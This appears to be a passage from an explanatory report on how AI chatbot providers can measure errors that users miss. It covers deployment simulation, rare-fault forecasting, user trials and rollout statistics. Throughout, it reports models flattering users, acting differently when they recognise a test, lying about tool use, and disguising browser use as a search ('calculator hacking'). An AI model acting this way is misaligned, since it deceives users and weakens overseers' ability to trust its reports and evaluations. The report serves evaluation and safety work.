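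These experiments probably overstate how much people prefer flattery to a balanced answer. According to the preprint, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". There was no neutral version, so participants may have preferred the flattering one partly because they disliked being told off. A Reddit verdict on a family quarrel is also less certain than a fact about two drugs.

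Ratings from real users support the same conclusion. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic, used AI classifiers to look for conversations in which Claude might distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a user's false belief that someone was persecuting them. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of the 1.5 million conversations.

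The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Those with a moderate or severe risk of distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. Users who had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written for them, gave ratings well below average and often said they regretted what they had done. Users therefore rated some harmful interactions favourably when they did not recognise the harm.

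This comparison has weaknesses. People choose which conversations to rate, the classifiers make mistakes, and no one knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Sharma and colleagues also tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which scores answers during training, on 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of harm. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make harmful answers much more or less common.

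### How often do people spot a wrong answer?

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States for Google and the Ad Council. Most respondents knew that AI makes mistakes, and many said they checked its answers, for example against other online sources. But people may overstate how often they check, and they are least likely to check an answer that gives them no reason to doubt it.

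Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, studied how people respond when an answer fails them, using 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to have their conversations published in return for free access. An AI model classified 63% of the conversations as having failed in some way. In 79% of those, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. In 12%, the failure was visible, for example because the user complained or corrected the chatbot, and the remaining 9% were mixed.

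Users may have noticed more than 12% of failures, because someone who sees that an answer is useless may close the window without replying. In most of the conversations, the user wrote only one message. Among conversations with more than one message, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. "Failure" also covers much more than wrong facts, including answers that missed what the user wanted.

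The labels are uncertain too. Two AI models agreed on 94% of them, but both worked from the same summary of each conversation instead of the conversation itself. Their agreement shows that the method is consistent but doesn't show that it is accurate.

Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old questions. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, but most of the remaining failures were still invisible. The lower failure rate is informative, but the share that was invisible is much less so, because the original users never saw the new answers and could not have objected to them.

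### From errors to complaints

Complaints per answer equal the error rate multiplied by the share of errors users notice and the share of noticed errors they report.

Suppose that version A of a chatbot gets 2% of its answers wrong and users notice 30% of these errors. Version B gets 3% wrong, but its errors are harder to spot and users notice only 15%. With both versions, users report 5% of the errors they notice.

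| Per 100,000 answers | Version A | Version B | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong answers | 2,000 | 3,000 | +50% |
| Errors that users notice | 600 | 450 | −25% |
| Complaints | 30 | 22.5 | −25% |
| Errors that users do not notice | 1,400 | 2,550 | +82% |

Complaints fall whenever the share of errors that users notice and report shrinks by a larger factor than the error rate grows. Here, the error rate is 1.5 times as high and the share noticed is half as large, so complaints fall by a quarter (1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75). Unnoticed errors, which people are most likely to act on, rise by 82%.

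The share of errors that users notice could plausibly fall as models improve, because developers may remove the most obvious faults first. In the comparison by Potts and Sudhof, the original answers drifted off topic in 74 of 2,000 cases, and those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Cases in which the model made an unstated assumption about the request fell less, from 316 to 199. Most people would notice an off-topic answer, but a hidden assumption can be easy to miss.

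The 5% reporting rate is an assumption. Doctors leave most suspected drug harms unreported even though reporting is part of their professional culture, and a chatbot user who spots a mistake can rephrase the question instead of reporting it. The rate can also change suddenly. If OpenAI or Google made the thumbs-down button more prominent and twice as many people used it, version B would receive 45 complaints per 100,000 answers even if it made no more mistakes than before.

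A provider cannot calculate its error rate from complaints alone. If users report 5% of the errors they notice, 30 complaints per 100,000 answers could mean an error rate of 2% when users notice 30% of errors, or 4% when they notice 15%.

### Who could notice the error?

Errors differ in who has the knowledge and the opportunity to notice them, and this largely determines what reaches the provider.

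| Who could notice | Example | What the provider is likely to see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user, at once | Code that does not run | A correction in the chat or a thumbs-down |
| The user, later | A wrong opening time, or a message the user regrets sending | A late complaint, if the user bothers to return |
| Only an expert | A dangerous combination of drugs | Often a satisfied user |
| Only someone who sees many users | Advice that leans slightly too often towards one choice | Nothing unusual in any single conversation |

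Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where programmers can run the code and are often willing to argue with the chatbot. A provider that pooled complaints about code and medicine could mistake an improvement in coding for a general one.

A long delay can keep users from connecting an error to the AI's answer. Someone who arrives at a closed museum will probably remember where the opening time came from, but someone who loses a tenancy dispute two years after asking about a clause may blame the landlord or the court. The ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied could reflect regret only if users rated the conversation after realising what had gone wrong.

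Some errors are hard to notice because the answer gives no hint of them. For *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), researchers planted errors in four of ten statements that a chatbot made about data. One statement said that email brought in roughly 45% of traffic among people aged 45 to 70, but the researchers had removed the step that selected this age group. The statement reads well, and a user can find the mistake only by checking how the chatbot calculated the number.

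Students describe a similar divide in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026). They most often mentioned faulty citations and invented information, whereas flawed reasoning takes subject knowledge to detect and tends to go unnoticed. Surveys like this are biased because people can describe only the errors they caught. A provider that asked users which mistakes to fix first would get a list weighted towards those they already catch.

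Even an expert can miss an error that only appears across many answers. Suppose that good advisers would recommend settling in about half of tenant disputes of a certain kind, and a chatbot recommends it in 60%. A housing lawyer could read any one of those conversations and find the advice defensible. To discover that the chatbot was leading some tenants to give up good cases, someone would have to compare its advice in hundreds of similar conversations with what good advisers recommend.

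Users may not notice flattery that increases gradually, because each compliment looks like ordinary politeness. Similarly, a psychiatrist might recognise signs of a mental health crisis in a single conversation, but could not tell from it how many other users show them. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people.

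## What can be tested before release?

Before release, a provider can look for errors users would miss. It can have a new model answer questions people have already asked to see how the answers will change. It can also have people use the model in a trial to see what they do with the answers.

### Deployment simulation

Traditional safety tests use questions written for the purpose or chosen for their difficulty. They can show that a model can misbehave, but not how often it will do so in ordinary use. Models can also recognise these tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled almost all the traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. If a model behaves better when it appears to be in a test, the results will be too favourable.

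Deployment simulation, which OpenAI used on GPT-5.6 Sol, starts from conversations that users really had. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. OpenAI removes identifying details from recent ChatGPT conversations, picks users' messages at random, and keeps each conversation up to that message.
2. The new model writes the next answer, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real ChatGPT.
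3. An automated audit searches the new answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. OpenAI freezes the instructions for its graders, which are AI models that label each answer, and counts how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. These rates are the forecasts.
5. After release, the same graders label the new model's real answers, and OpenAI compares the results with the forecasts.

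If OpenAI changed the graders between the last two steps, it could not tell whether the model's behaviour or the measurement had changed.

Suppose the sample included the man who asked about taking ibuprofen with warfarin. The simulation would keep his question, discard the old answer and his thumbs-up, and have the new model answer instead.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They left out business customers, people who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and conversations with attached files. The forecasts may therefore not hold for someone who uploads a blood test or a tenancy agreement.

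### How accurate were the forecasts?

The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and most of the other nine were dishonest or evasive conduct, such as lying about what a tool had done. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a fault occurs in 10 out of 100,000 answers, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or about 7.

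A provider deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know which faults will get worse. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests, which reuse prompts that made earlier models misbehave. When a fault's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the existing tests. This sample is small and includes only forbidden content, because the existing tests did not cover the other faults. Across all 20 categories, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 84% of changes of that size.

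A provider can also make a forecast for free by assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but was no more accurate overall. Five of the forecasts show why:

| Cases per 100,000 answers | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 after release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
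| Concealing uncertainty | 244 | 339 | 247 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation results clearly indicated that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often. They also suggested that fabricated facts would fall by half, but these rose by a fifth. Without the error in that one category, the simulation would have been the most accurate method overall.

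The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 21 times too low. If OpenAI had used it to decide whether to move to the next stage of deployment, the company would have thought it had nearly eliminated a fault that had tripled.

Most of the largest errors arose because the simulation did not run the model quite as ChatGPT does. Williams and colleagues found this by having GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own real conversations, which should have reproduced the real rates but did not. They estimate that if the simulation had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspected was the main cause, but only forecasts for later models can show how much that helped.

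OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the release. It replaced them on 20 April, after improving the simulation. The team first looked at the results the next day, so it could not have adjusted the new forecasts to fit them, and the comparison is fair. But anyone deciding on the release in March would have had only the first set, which was also no more accurate than assuming no change.

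There is less evidence that audits can find new kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, before that model's release. They knew of no other new fault in the period, so the evidence is a single retrospective success.

### Faults too rare to sample

OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, so a fault just below that rate could still affect thousands of its answers a week. Larger samples would help, but a sample of a million messages has only about a 10% chance of including a fault that occurs once in ten million.

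Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast rare faults from small tests. An ordinary test records only whether the model gave a bad answer. But a tester can use the model's probabilities for each next piece of text to calculate how likely a particular bad answer was, even if the model did not give it. One question might have a one in a billion chance of producing that answer, and another one in a thousand. The questions with the highest chances matter most because the fault is likely to appear there first.

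Engineers face a similar problem when they have 50 years of river records and need to know how high a once-in-500-years flood would be. Extreme-value theory helps them because the highest values in a sample often grow in a regular way as the sample gets larger. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score and extend a straight line through the highest scores:

score = −ln(−ln p)

highest score among n questions ≈ a + b × ln n

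The test results determine a and b. In a made-up example, the tester measures the first two rows and calculates the rest:

| Number of questions | Highest chance of the bad answer |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million | 1 in 340 |
| 10 million | 1 in 80 |

In a test of 1,000 questions, the model would almost certainly give only safe answers. But a set of ten million questions would probably include at least one that produces an unsafe answer about once every 80 times it is asked.

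Jones and colleagues tested the method on behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis and taking actions to gain power. The method could predict these behaviours for up to a thousand times as many questions as the test contained. The forecasts depend on later questions resembling those in the test, which they may not do after a product change or when people deliberately try to make the model fail.

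For ordinary errors, the tester also has to specify the bad answer in advance. A tester could calculate the chance that a model answers "yes" when someone on warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe, but nobody could list every wrong answer on every subject. Williams and colleagues suggest methods of this kind for future versions of deployment simulation but did not test them on ChatGPT conversations, so it remains unclear how well the methods would forecast rare faults in real use.

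### Can outsiders run a simulation?

Outside researchers usually cannot see a provider's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer OpenAI models write the final answer in about 100,000 of these conversations.

The resulting forecasts were informative but less accurate. Williams and colleagues report that they were off by a factor of 2.4 on average with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would show more of a given fault, they were right 64% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. Outsiders also usually cannot see a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to detect some kinds of dishonesty. Hiding this reasoning from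 the graders appeared to make the forecasts for those faults somewhat worse.

WildChat consists largely of short, simple chats, and about 3% of the sampled conversations contained only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for six faults they associate with tools and longer tasks. These six include fabricated facts and concealed uncertainty, so the public data are least reliable for some of the faults most similar to ordinary wrong answers.

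A public collection lets researchers give every company's models the same questions. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 15 models from four companies, using an OpenAI model as the judge. They acknowledge that the judge might favour other OpenAI models.

### Would a simulation catch a wrong answer?

The warfarin answer would probably pass all 20 of OpenAI's checks, because none of them covers plain factual error. "Fabricated facts" covers only statements that a model presents as true even though its written reasoning indicates that they are not. "Conceals uncertainty" covers uncertain or incomplete information that the model presents as certain or complete. Neither description would clearly fit if the model also treated ibuprofen as safe in its reasoning.

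OpenAI could add such a category, since it describes the simulation as a general technique for measuring any property of a model's answers. The hard part is building the grader. A grader can catch a lie about a tool by comparing the answer with the record of what the tool did, but it can't catch a wrong answer about medicine without the right one, and a grader built on the same model may make the same mistake.

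Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, explain in *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) how to build an AI grader for health answers. The grader should follow written scoring rules and preferably come from a different family of models than the one it grades. Developers should check its labels against expert judgments of the same answers, because AI graders tend to favour long answers and answers like their own. The scoring should also cover dangerous omissions, such as failing to mention that a patient should not take a certain drug.

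Experts do not always agree. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues say that two physicians' ratings commonly diverge by 30–40% or more. Doctors may disagree, for example, about whether a week-old cough needs an appointment. I would start with questions that have settled answers, such as whether warfarin interacts with ibuprofen, what the maximum dose of a drug is, or when a legal deadline falls. A provider could pick such questions from the random conversations in its simulation, and pay pharmacists and lawyers to check the answers its graders were unsure about and some of those they had passed.

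### What happens when people use the model?

A deployment simulation normally stops after one answer, so it cannot show whether the user left out an important symptom, misunderstood the reply or ignored it. Bean, Payne and colleagues studied these problems in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK (*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). Each participant received one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who suddenly develops a terrible headache at the cinema. They had to say what might be wrong and choose one of five actions, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance.

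The researchers randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, such as an internet search. When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming a condition.

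The conversations show where information was lost. When people described the scenario in their own words, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of cases. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out necessary details. The models also suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were right, and people were poor at picking out the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

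Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. In some scenarios, fewer than 20% of the people using a model got the answer right, even though the model scored over 80% on related medical exam questions. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with AI models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than the real people did. Their results also did not predict which scenarios people would find difficult.

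Simulated users can work better for a narrow task. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Brazilian bank Nubank used them to test versions of a chatbot that helps customers with their cards. Across four versions, failure scores from simulated conversations closely tracked those from real ones. But Nubank was measuring how the chatbot handled requests, while Bean and colleagues were measuring what people concluded from a chatbot's advice, which is harder to imitate. Nubank also judged the live results by customer satisfaction and by how many customers managed without human help, neither of which would reveal a wrong answer that a customer believed.

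The trial by Bean and colleagues ran between August and October 2024, so its figures do not apply to current models. Participants were also imagining an illness, and people who are really ill may try harder or panic. But the method can be reused with any model. The researchers collected 2,400 responses in under eight weeks and paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total. For a provider, time would be a bigger obstacle than the cost of these payments. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, so a trial of this length would have to start well before the final version was ready, or focus on fewer scenarios.

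### A field trial in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, a tool built on a language model, during real patient visits. The tool comments on a clinician's decisions, and the clinician remains responsible for the patient. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), the first version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. Penda audited 100 randomly selected cases and saw some improvements in care, but clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits. The next version ran automatically in the background and alerted clinicians to possible mistakes.

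Penda and OpenAI then compared clinicians with and without the new version across 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. Because the physicians reviewed visits whether or not anyone had complained, they could find errors that neither the patient nor the clinician had noticed.

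Penda's users were clinicians, who can often recognise bad advice, so the results do not show that the same model would be safe for patients to use alone. The order of Penda's steps would still suit a chatbot provider. Penda checked a small random sample, found that clinicians were not using the tool enough, changed the design, and only then measured the tool's effect on a large number of patients.

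### The test of ChatGPT Health

On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a service within ChatGPT that gives health advice, including how urgently to see a doctor. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The versions differed in details such as the patient's race and sex, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. For each version, ChatGPT Health chose one of four levels of urgency. In 33 of 64 answers about emergencies (52%), it advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours instead of going to the emergency department at once.

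The 52% figure comes from answers about only two illnesses. Of the 33 errors, 28 were about an asthma attack and five were about diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. In another 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never understated the urgency.

The format of the test also affects the result. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave one version of each of the 60 cases to six other models. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself. For the same two emergencies, the share of answers that understated the urgency depended on how they asked:

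| How the researchers asked | Answers that understated the urgency |
| --- | --- |
| Original test, with a choice of four letters | 17% |
| In a patient's words, with a free answer | 50% |
| In a patient's words, with a choice of four letters | 21% |

All the free-form answers that counted as errors advised prompt care, typically the same day, and most also specified when to go straight to the emergency department. AI judges had to convert this advice into a single letter to score it, and they chose the one for "within 24–48 hours". A physician who checked some of the answers disagreed that the asthma case clearly required the emergency department.

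The test therefore does not show that ChatGPT Health mishandles half of all real emergencies. Another failure is harder to attribute to the scoring. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave ChatGPT Health a description of a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the description contained only symptoms and history, all 16 answers showed a banner with a crisis helpline. When the researchers added normal laboratory results, the banner appeared in none of the 16 answers, although the person was in just as much danger.

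The researchers began their test two days after the launch and finished in three days, according to the supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. OpenAI could have commissioned a similar test before the launch. Outside doctors could have settled the correct answers first, which would have exposed the disagreement over asthma. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also recommend letting the model ask questions and giving it scripted replies, since about a third of the free answers contained a question for the patient. OpenAI could then have given the same cases to members of the public and counted how many chose to go to hospital when they should have.

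Tests of this kind can also reveal differences between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared newer models on questions about breathing problems. In 50 high-risk cases, the urgency was understated 4 times by ChatGPT-5.5, 8 times by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 times by Grok 4.1. The average user would be unlikely to notice these differences, because few people ask about more than one or two emergencies.

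## How large should each stage be, and when should it stop?

Suppose experts read 10,000 randomly chosen conversations with a new chatbot version and find no dangerous advice. If the provider handles 100 million conversations a day, the new version could still give dangerous advice in as many as 30,000 of them. A provider can use the number of clean checks to estimate the highest likely failure rate and decide how far to widen a release.

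### What can a clean sample rule out?

Let p be the true share of conversations that contain a failure. The chance that one randomly chosen conversation is fine is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent ones are all fine is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after n clean checks, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. If the true rate were above 3/n, a sample with no events would occur less than 5% of the time.

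Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to keyhole surgery. They collected published reports in which no patient had died or lost a limb because the surgeon had damaged a major blood vessel. Depending on the report, the true rate could still have been as high as 4 or 120 in 1,000 operations. They thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend a technique on the basis of one such report.

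| Clean checks | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per day in 100 million conversations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

One failure in the sample raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

These limits are cautious upper bounds on the failure rate, not forecasts of it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback) warns that such bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, and recommends using what is already known. If the previous version failed once in 50,000 conversations and the new one is very similar, the new rate is probably closer to 1 in 50,000 than to 3 in 10,000. But a provider can misjudge how similar two versions are, as the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra showed.

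The limit is more useful for choosing the size of the next stage. Suppose a provider is willing to risk 30 dangerous answers in a stage. If experts check 1,000 conversations and find no dangerous answers, the highest plausible rate is 3 in 1,000, so the next stage should have at most 10,000 conversations. After 10,000 clean checks, it could have 100,000. Each stage can therefore be about ten times as large as the number of conversations checked so far. Opening the chatbot to 100 million conversations a day would require clean checks of ten million conversations, far more than experts could read. At some point the provider has to accept a higher risk or rely on automated graders.

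### Comparing two versions

Ordinary wrong answers are too common for a clean sample, so the provider has to compare the new version's error rate with the old one's. The number of checked answers it needs from each version is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally good, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For error rates of 1.0% and 1.2%:

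n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.011856) / 0.002² ≈ 42,600

The provider would need about 85,000 checked answers in total. At two minutes per answer, an expert would need more than 2,800 hours to check them. The work may be worth paying for, because if people ask 100 million questions a day, an increase of 0.2 percentage points means 200,000 more wrong answers each day.

The number of answers needed depends mostly on how small a difference the provider wants to detect. About 2,300 answers per version are enough to distinguish a rate of 1% from 2%, but distinguishing 1.0% from 1.1% takes about 163,000. The provider can therefore catch a much worse version in a small early stage, but will usually miss one that is only slightly worse.

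A provider needs fewer questions if it gives both versions the same ones, as in a deployment simulation. Suppose both versions fail on 0.8% of the questions, only the old one fails on another 0.2%, and only the new one fails on another 0.4%. The error rates are again 1.0% and 1.2%, but about 11,800 questions are enough, because the questions that both versions fail on no longer add noise to the comparison.

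It is better for a stage gate to require evidence that any increase in errors is smaller than an agreed amount, such as 0.2 percentage points, than to require only that a test find no significant increase. With 2,000 answers per version, a test has about a 9% chance of detecting a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, so under the second rule a provider that checks fewer answers is more likely to pass. Suppose both versions get 1.0% of their sampled answers wrong. With 2,000 answers per version, the true increase could plausibly be as large as 0.6 points, so the release would fail the first rule. With 42,600 answers per version, the increase could plausibly be only as large as about 0.13 points, so the release would pass.

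### Many conversations from a few users

All these formulas assume that the checks are independent. A person who takes warfarin may ask about it in ten conversations, and a model that is wrong in one is more likely to be wrong in the others. The provider therefore learns less from those ten conversations than from one conversation with each of ten people.

A standard adjustment for clustering divides the number of conversations by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of conversations per user and r measures how strongly failures cluster within users. The value of r is 0 when there is no clustering and 1 when either all of a user's conversations fail or none do. Suppose an early stage produces 10,000 conversations, 20 from each of 500 users, and r is 0.2. They give about as much information as 10,000 / 4.8, or about 2,100, independent conversations. If none of them failed, the rule of three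 would give an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.14% instead of 0.03%.

This problem has little effect on a random sample from 100 million conversations because few users will appear in it twice. It is worst in early stages, when a few hundred enthusiasts may use the new version all day. The provider can then check one conversation per user or account for the clustering in its analysis. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which compares AI and human reviews of scientific papers, used the second approach. Its 65,704 pairs of review points came from only 82 papers, so the researchers measured the uncertainty by repeating the calculation 10,000 times, each time drawing whole papers at random instead of single pairs. A chatbot provider could draw whole users in the same way.

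### Mistakes by the grader

An AI grader can read far more answers than experts can, but it makes mistakes of its own. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty answers that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers that it passes. Suppose 0.1% of answers are faulty, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 answers:

| | Flagged | Passed | All |
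| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Acceptable | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| All | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged answers, or about 8%, are faulty. Acceptable answers are so much more common than faulty ones that wrongly flagging 1% of them produces most of the flags. A provider that counted every flagged answer as faulty would report an error rate about eleven times too high.

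If the provider knows how often the grader is wrong, it can correct the estimate. The flagged answers are the faulty ones that the grader catches plus the acceptable ones that it flags by mistake:

flag rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI graders. The provider estimates sensitivity and specificity by comparing the grader's labels with experts' labels on the same answers.

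When faults are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can make the corrected rate badly wrong. If the provider believed specificity was 99% but it was really 98.9%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, twice the real figure. If it was really 99.1%, the corrected rate would be slightly below zero, which is impossible. Experts would have to label about 38,000 acceptable answers to measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, GPT-5.4 correctly rejected 91 of the 94 pairs that experts considered different, so it could plausibly flag from about 1% to 9% of such pairs by mistake. That range is acceptable for measuring something common but far too wide for measuring a fault that affects one answer in 1,000.

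*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an extreme case, an AI grader that checked live conversations in which other AI systems carried out transactions for people. The grader caught only about a fifth of the kinds of failure present. A near-zero flag rate from such a grader provides almost no information about the true failure rate unless people independently check some of the conversations.

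For rare faults, it is usually better for experts to read every flagged answer and a random sample of those the grader passed. In the example, they would confirm 90 faults among the 1,089 flagged answers. If they then read 2,000 of the passed answers, they would probably find no faults, and the rule of three would give an upper limit on missed faults of 0.15% of the 98,911 passed answers, or about 148. The total would be between 90 and 238. Reading more of the passed answers would narrow that range.

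Grader mistakes also make it harder to compare versions. Hammad, Davis and Afsar (2024), in *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, explain that when random mistakes in classifying harm are equally common in both groups of a drug study, they tend to make a real difference between the groups look smaller. If two versions had error rates of 1.0% and 1.2%, the same grader would flag 1.89% and 2.07% of their answers. The provider would then need about 96,000 answers per version to detect the difference, up from 42,600 without grader mistakes.

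Mistakes are more dangerous when the grader makes them at different rates on the two versions, because flags, like complaints, can then fall while errors rise. If the grader catches 90% of the old version's errors but only 60% of the new version's, it will flag fewer errors in the new version even if they are 20% more common there. The provider therefore has to measure the grader's accuracy again on answers from the new version, which requires fresh expert labels at every major release.

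### Checking every week without too many false alarms

A provider will want to check its figures throughout a stage so that it can stop quickly if something goes wrong. But as in drug trials, repeated checks make false alarms more likely. With 20 checks at the usual 5% standard, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 25%.

Vaccine researchers correct for this with sequential tests. In the Vaccine Safety Datalink, they compare the number of cases of an illness after vaccination with the number they would expect without any effect of the vaccine, often every week. One common test, developed by Martin Kulldorff and colleagues, calculates a score whenever there are more cases than expected:

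score = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ)

Here c is the number of cases so far and μ is the number expected. Before monitoring begins, the researchers decide how long it will last and how high the score must be to count as a signal. They set this threshold to keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%, however often they check the data.

Suppose a provider's old version gave one dangerous answer in 1,000, and experts will check 1,000 of the new version's answers each week for ten weeks. A plan of this size has a score limit of about 3.5. The table shows how many dangerous answers would trigger a signal.

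| Week | Expected so far | Signal if this were the only check | Signal with repeated checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 12 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 20 |

Checking every week requires stricter limits, but it means the provider can stop a very bad version after one week instead of ten. A moderate problem is harder to catch. If dangerous answers had become twice as common, the provider would still miss the change about a third of the time under this plan, so it might want to check more than 1,000 answers a week.

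Weekly monitoring of this kind detected a higher risk of fever-related seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Klein and colleagues (2010) later estimated one extra seizure for about every 2,300 children who received it instead of two separate injections.

A chatbot provider could reasonably accept more false alarms than vaccine researchers do. Suspending a vaccine leaves children unprotected, while holding a chatbot release for a few days usually does much less harm. The provider should still set the limits and the response to a signal in advance, because managers who are eager to launch will otherwise be tempted to explain bad figures away. It also needs to complete a minimum number of checks before it widens a release. If it could widen as soon as the figures looked good, it would sooner or later do so on figures that looked good only by chance.

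### Utah's acne pilot

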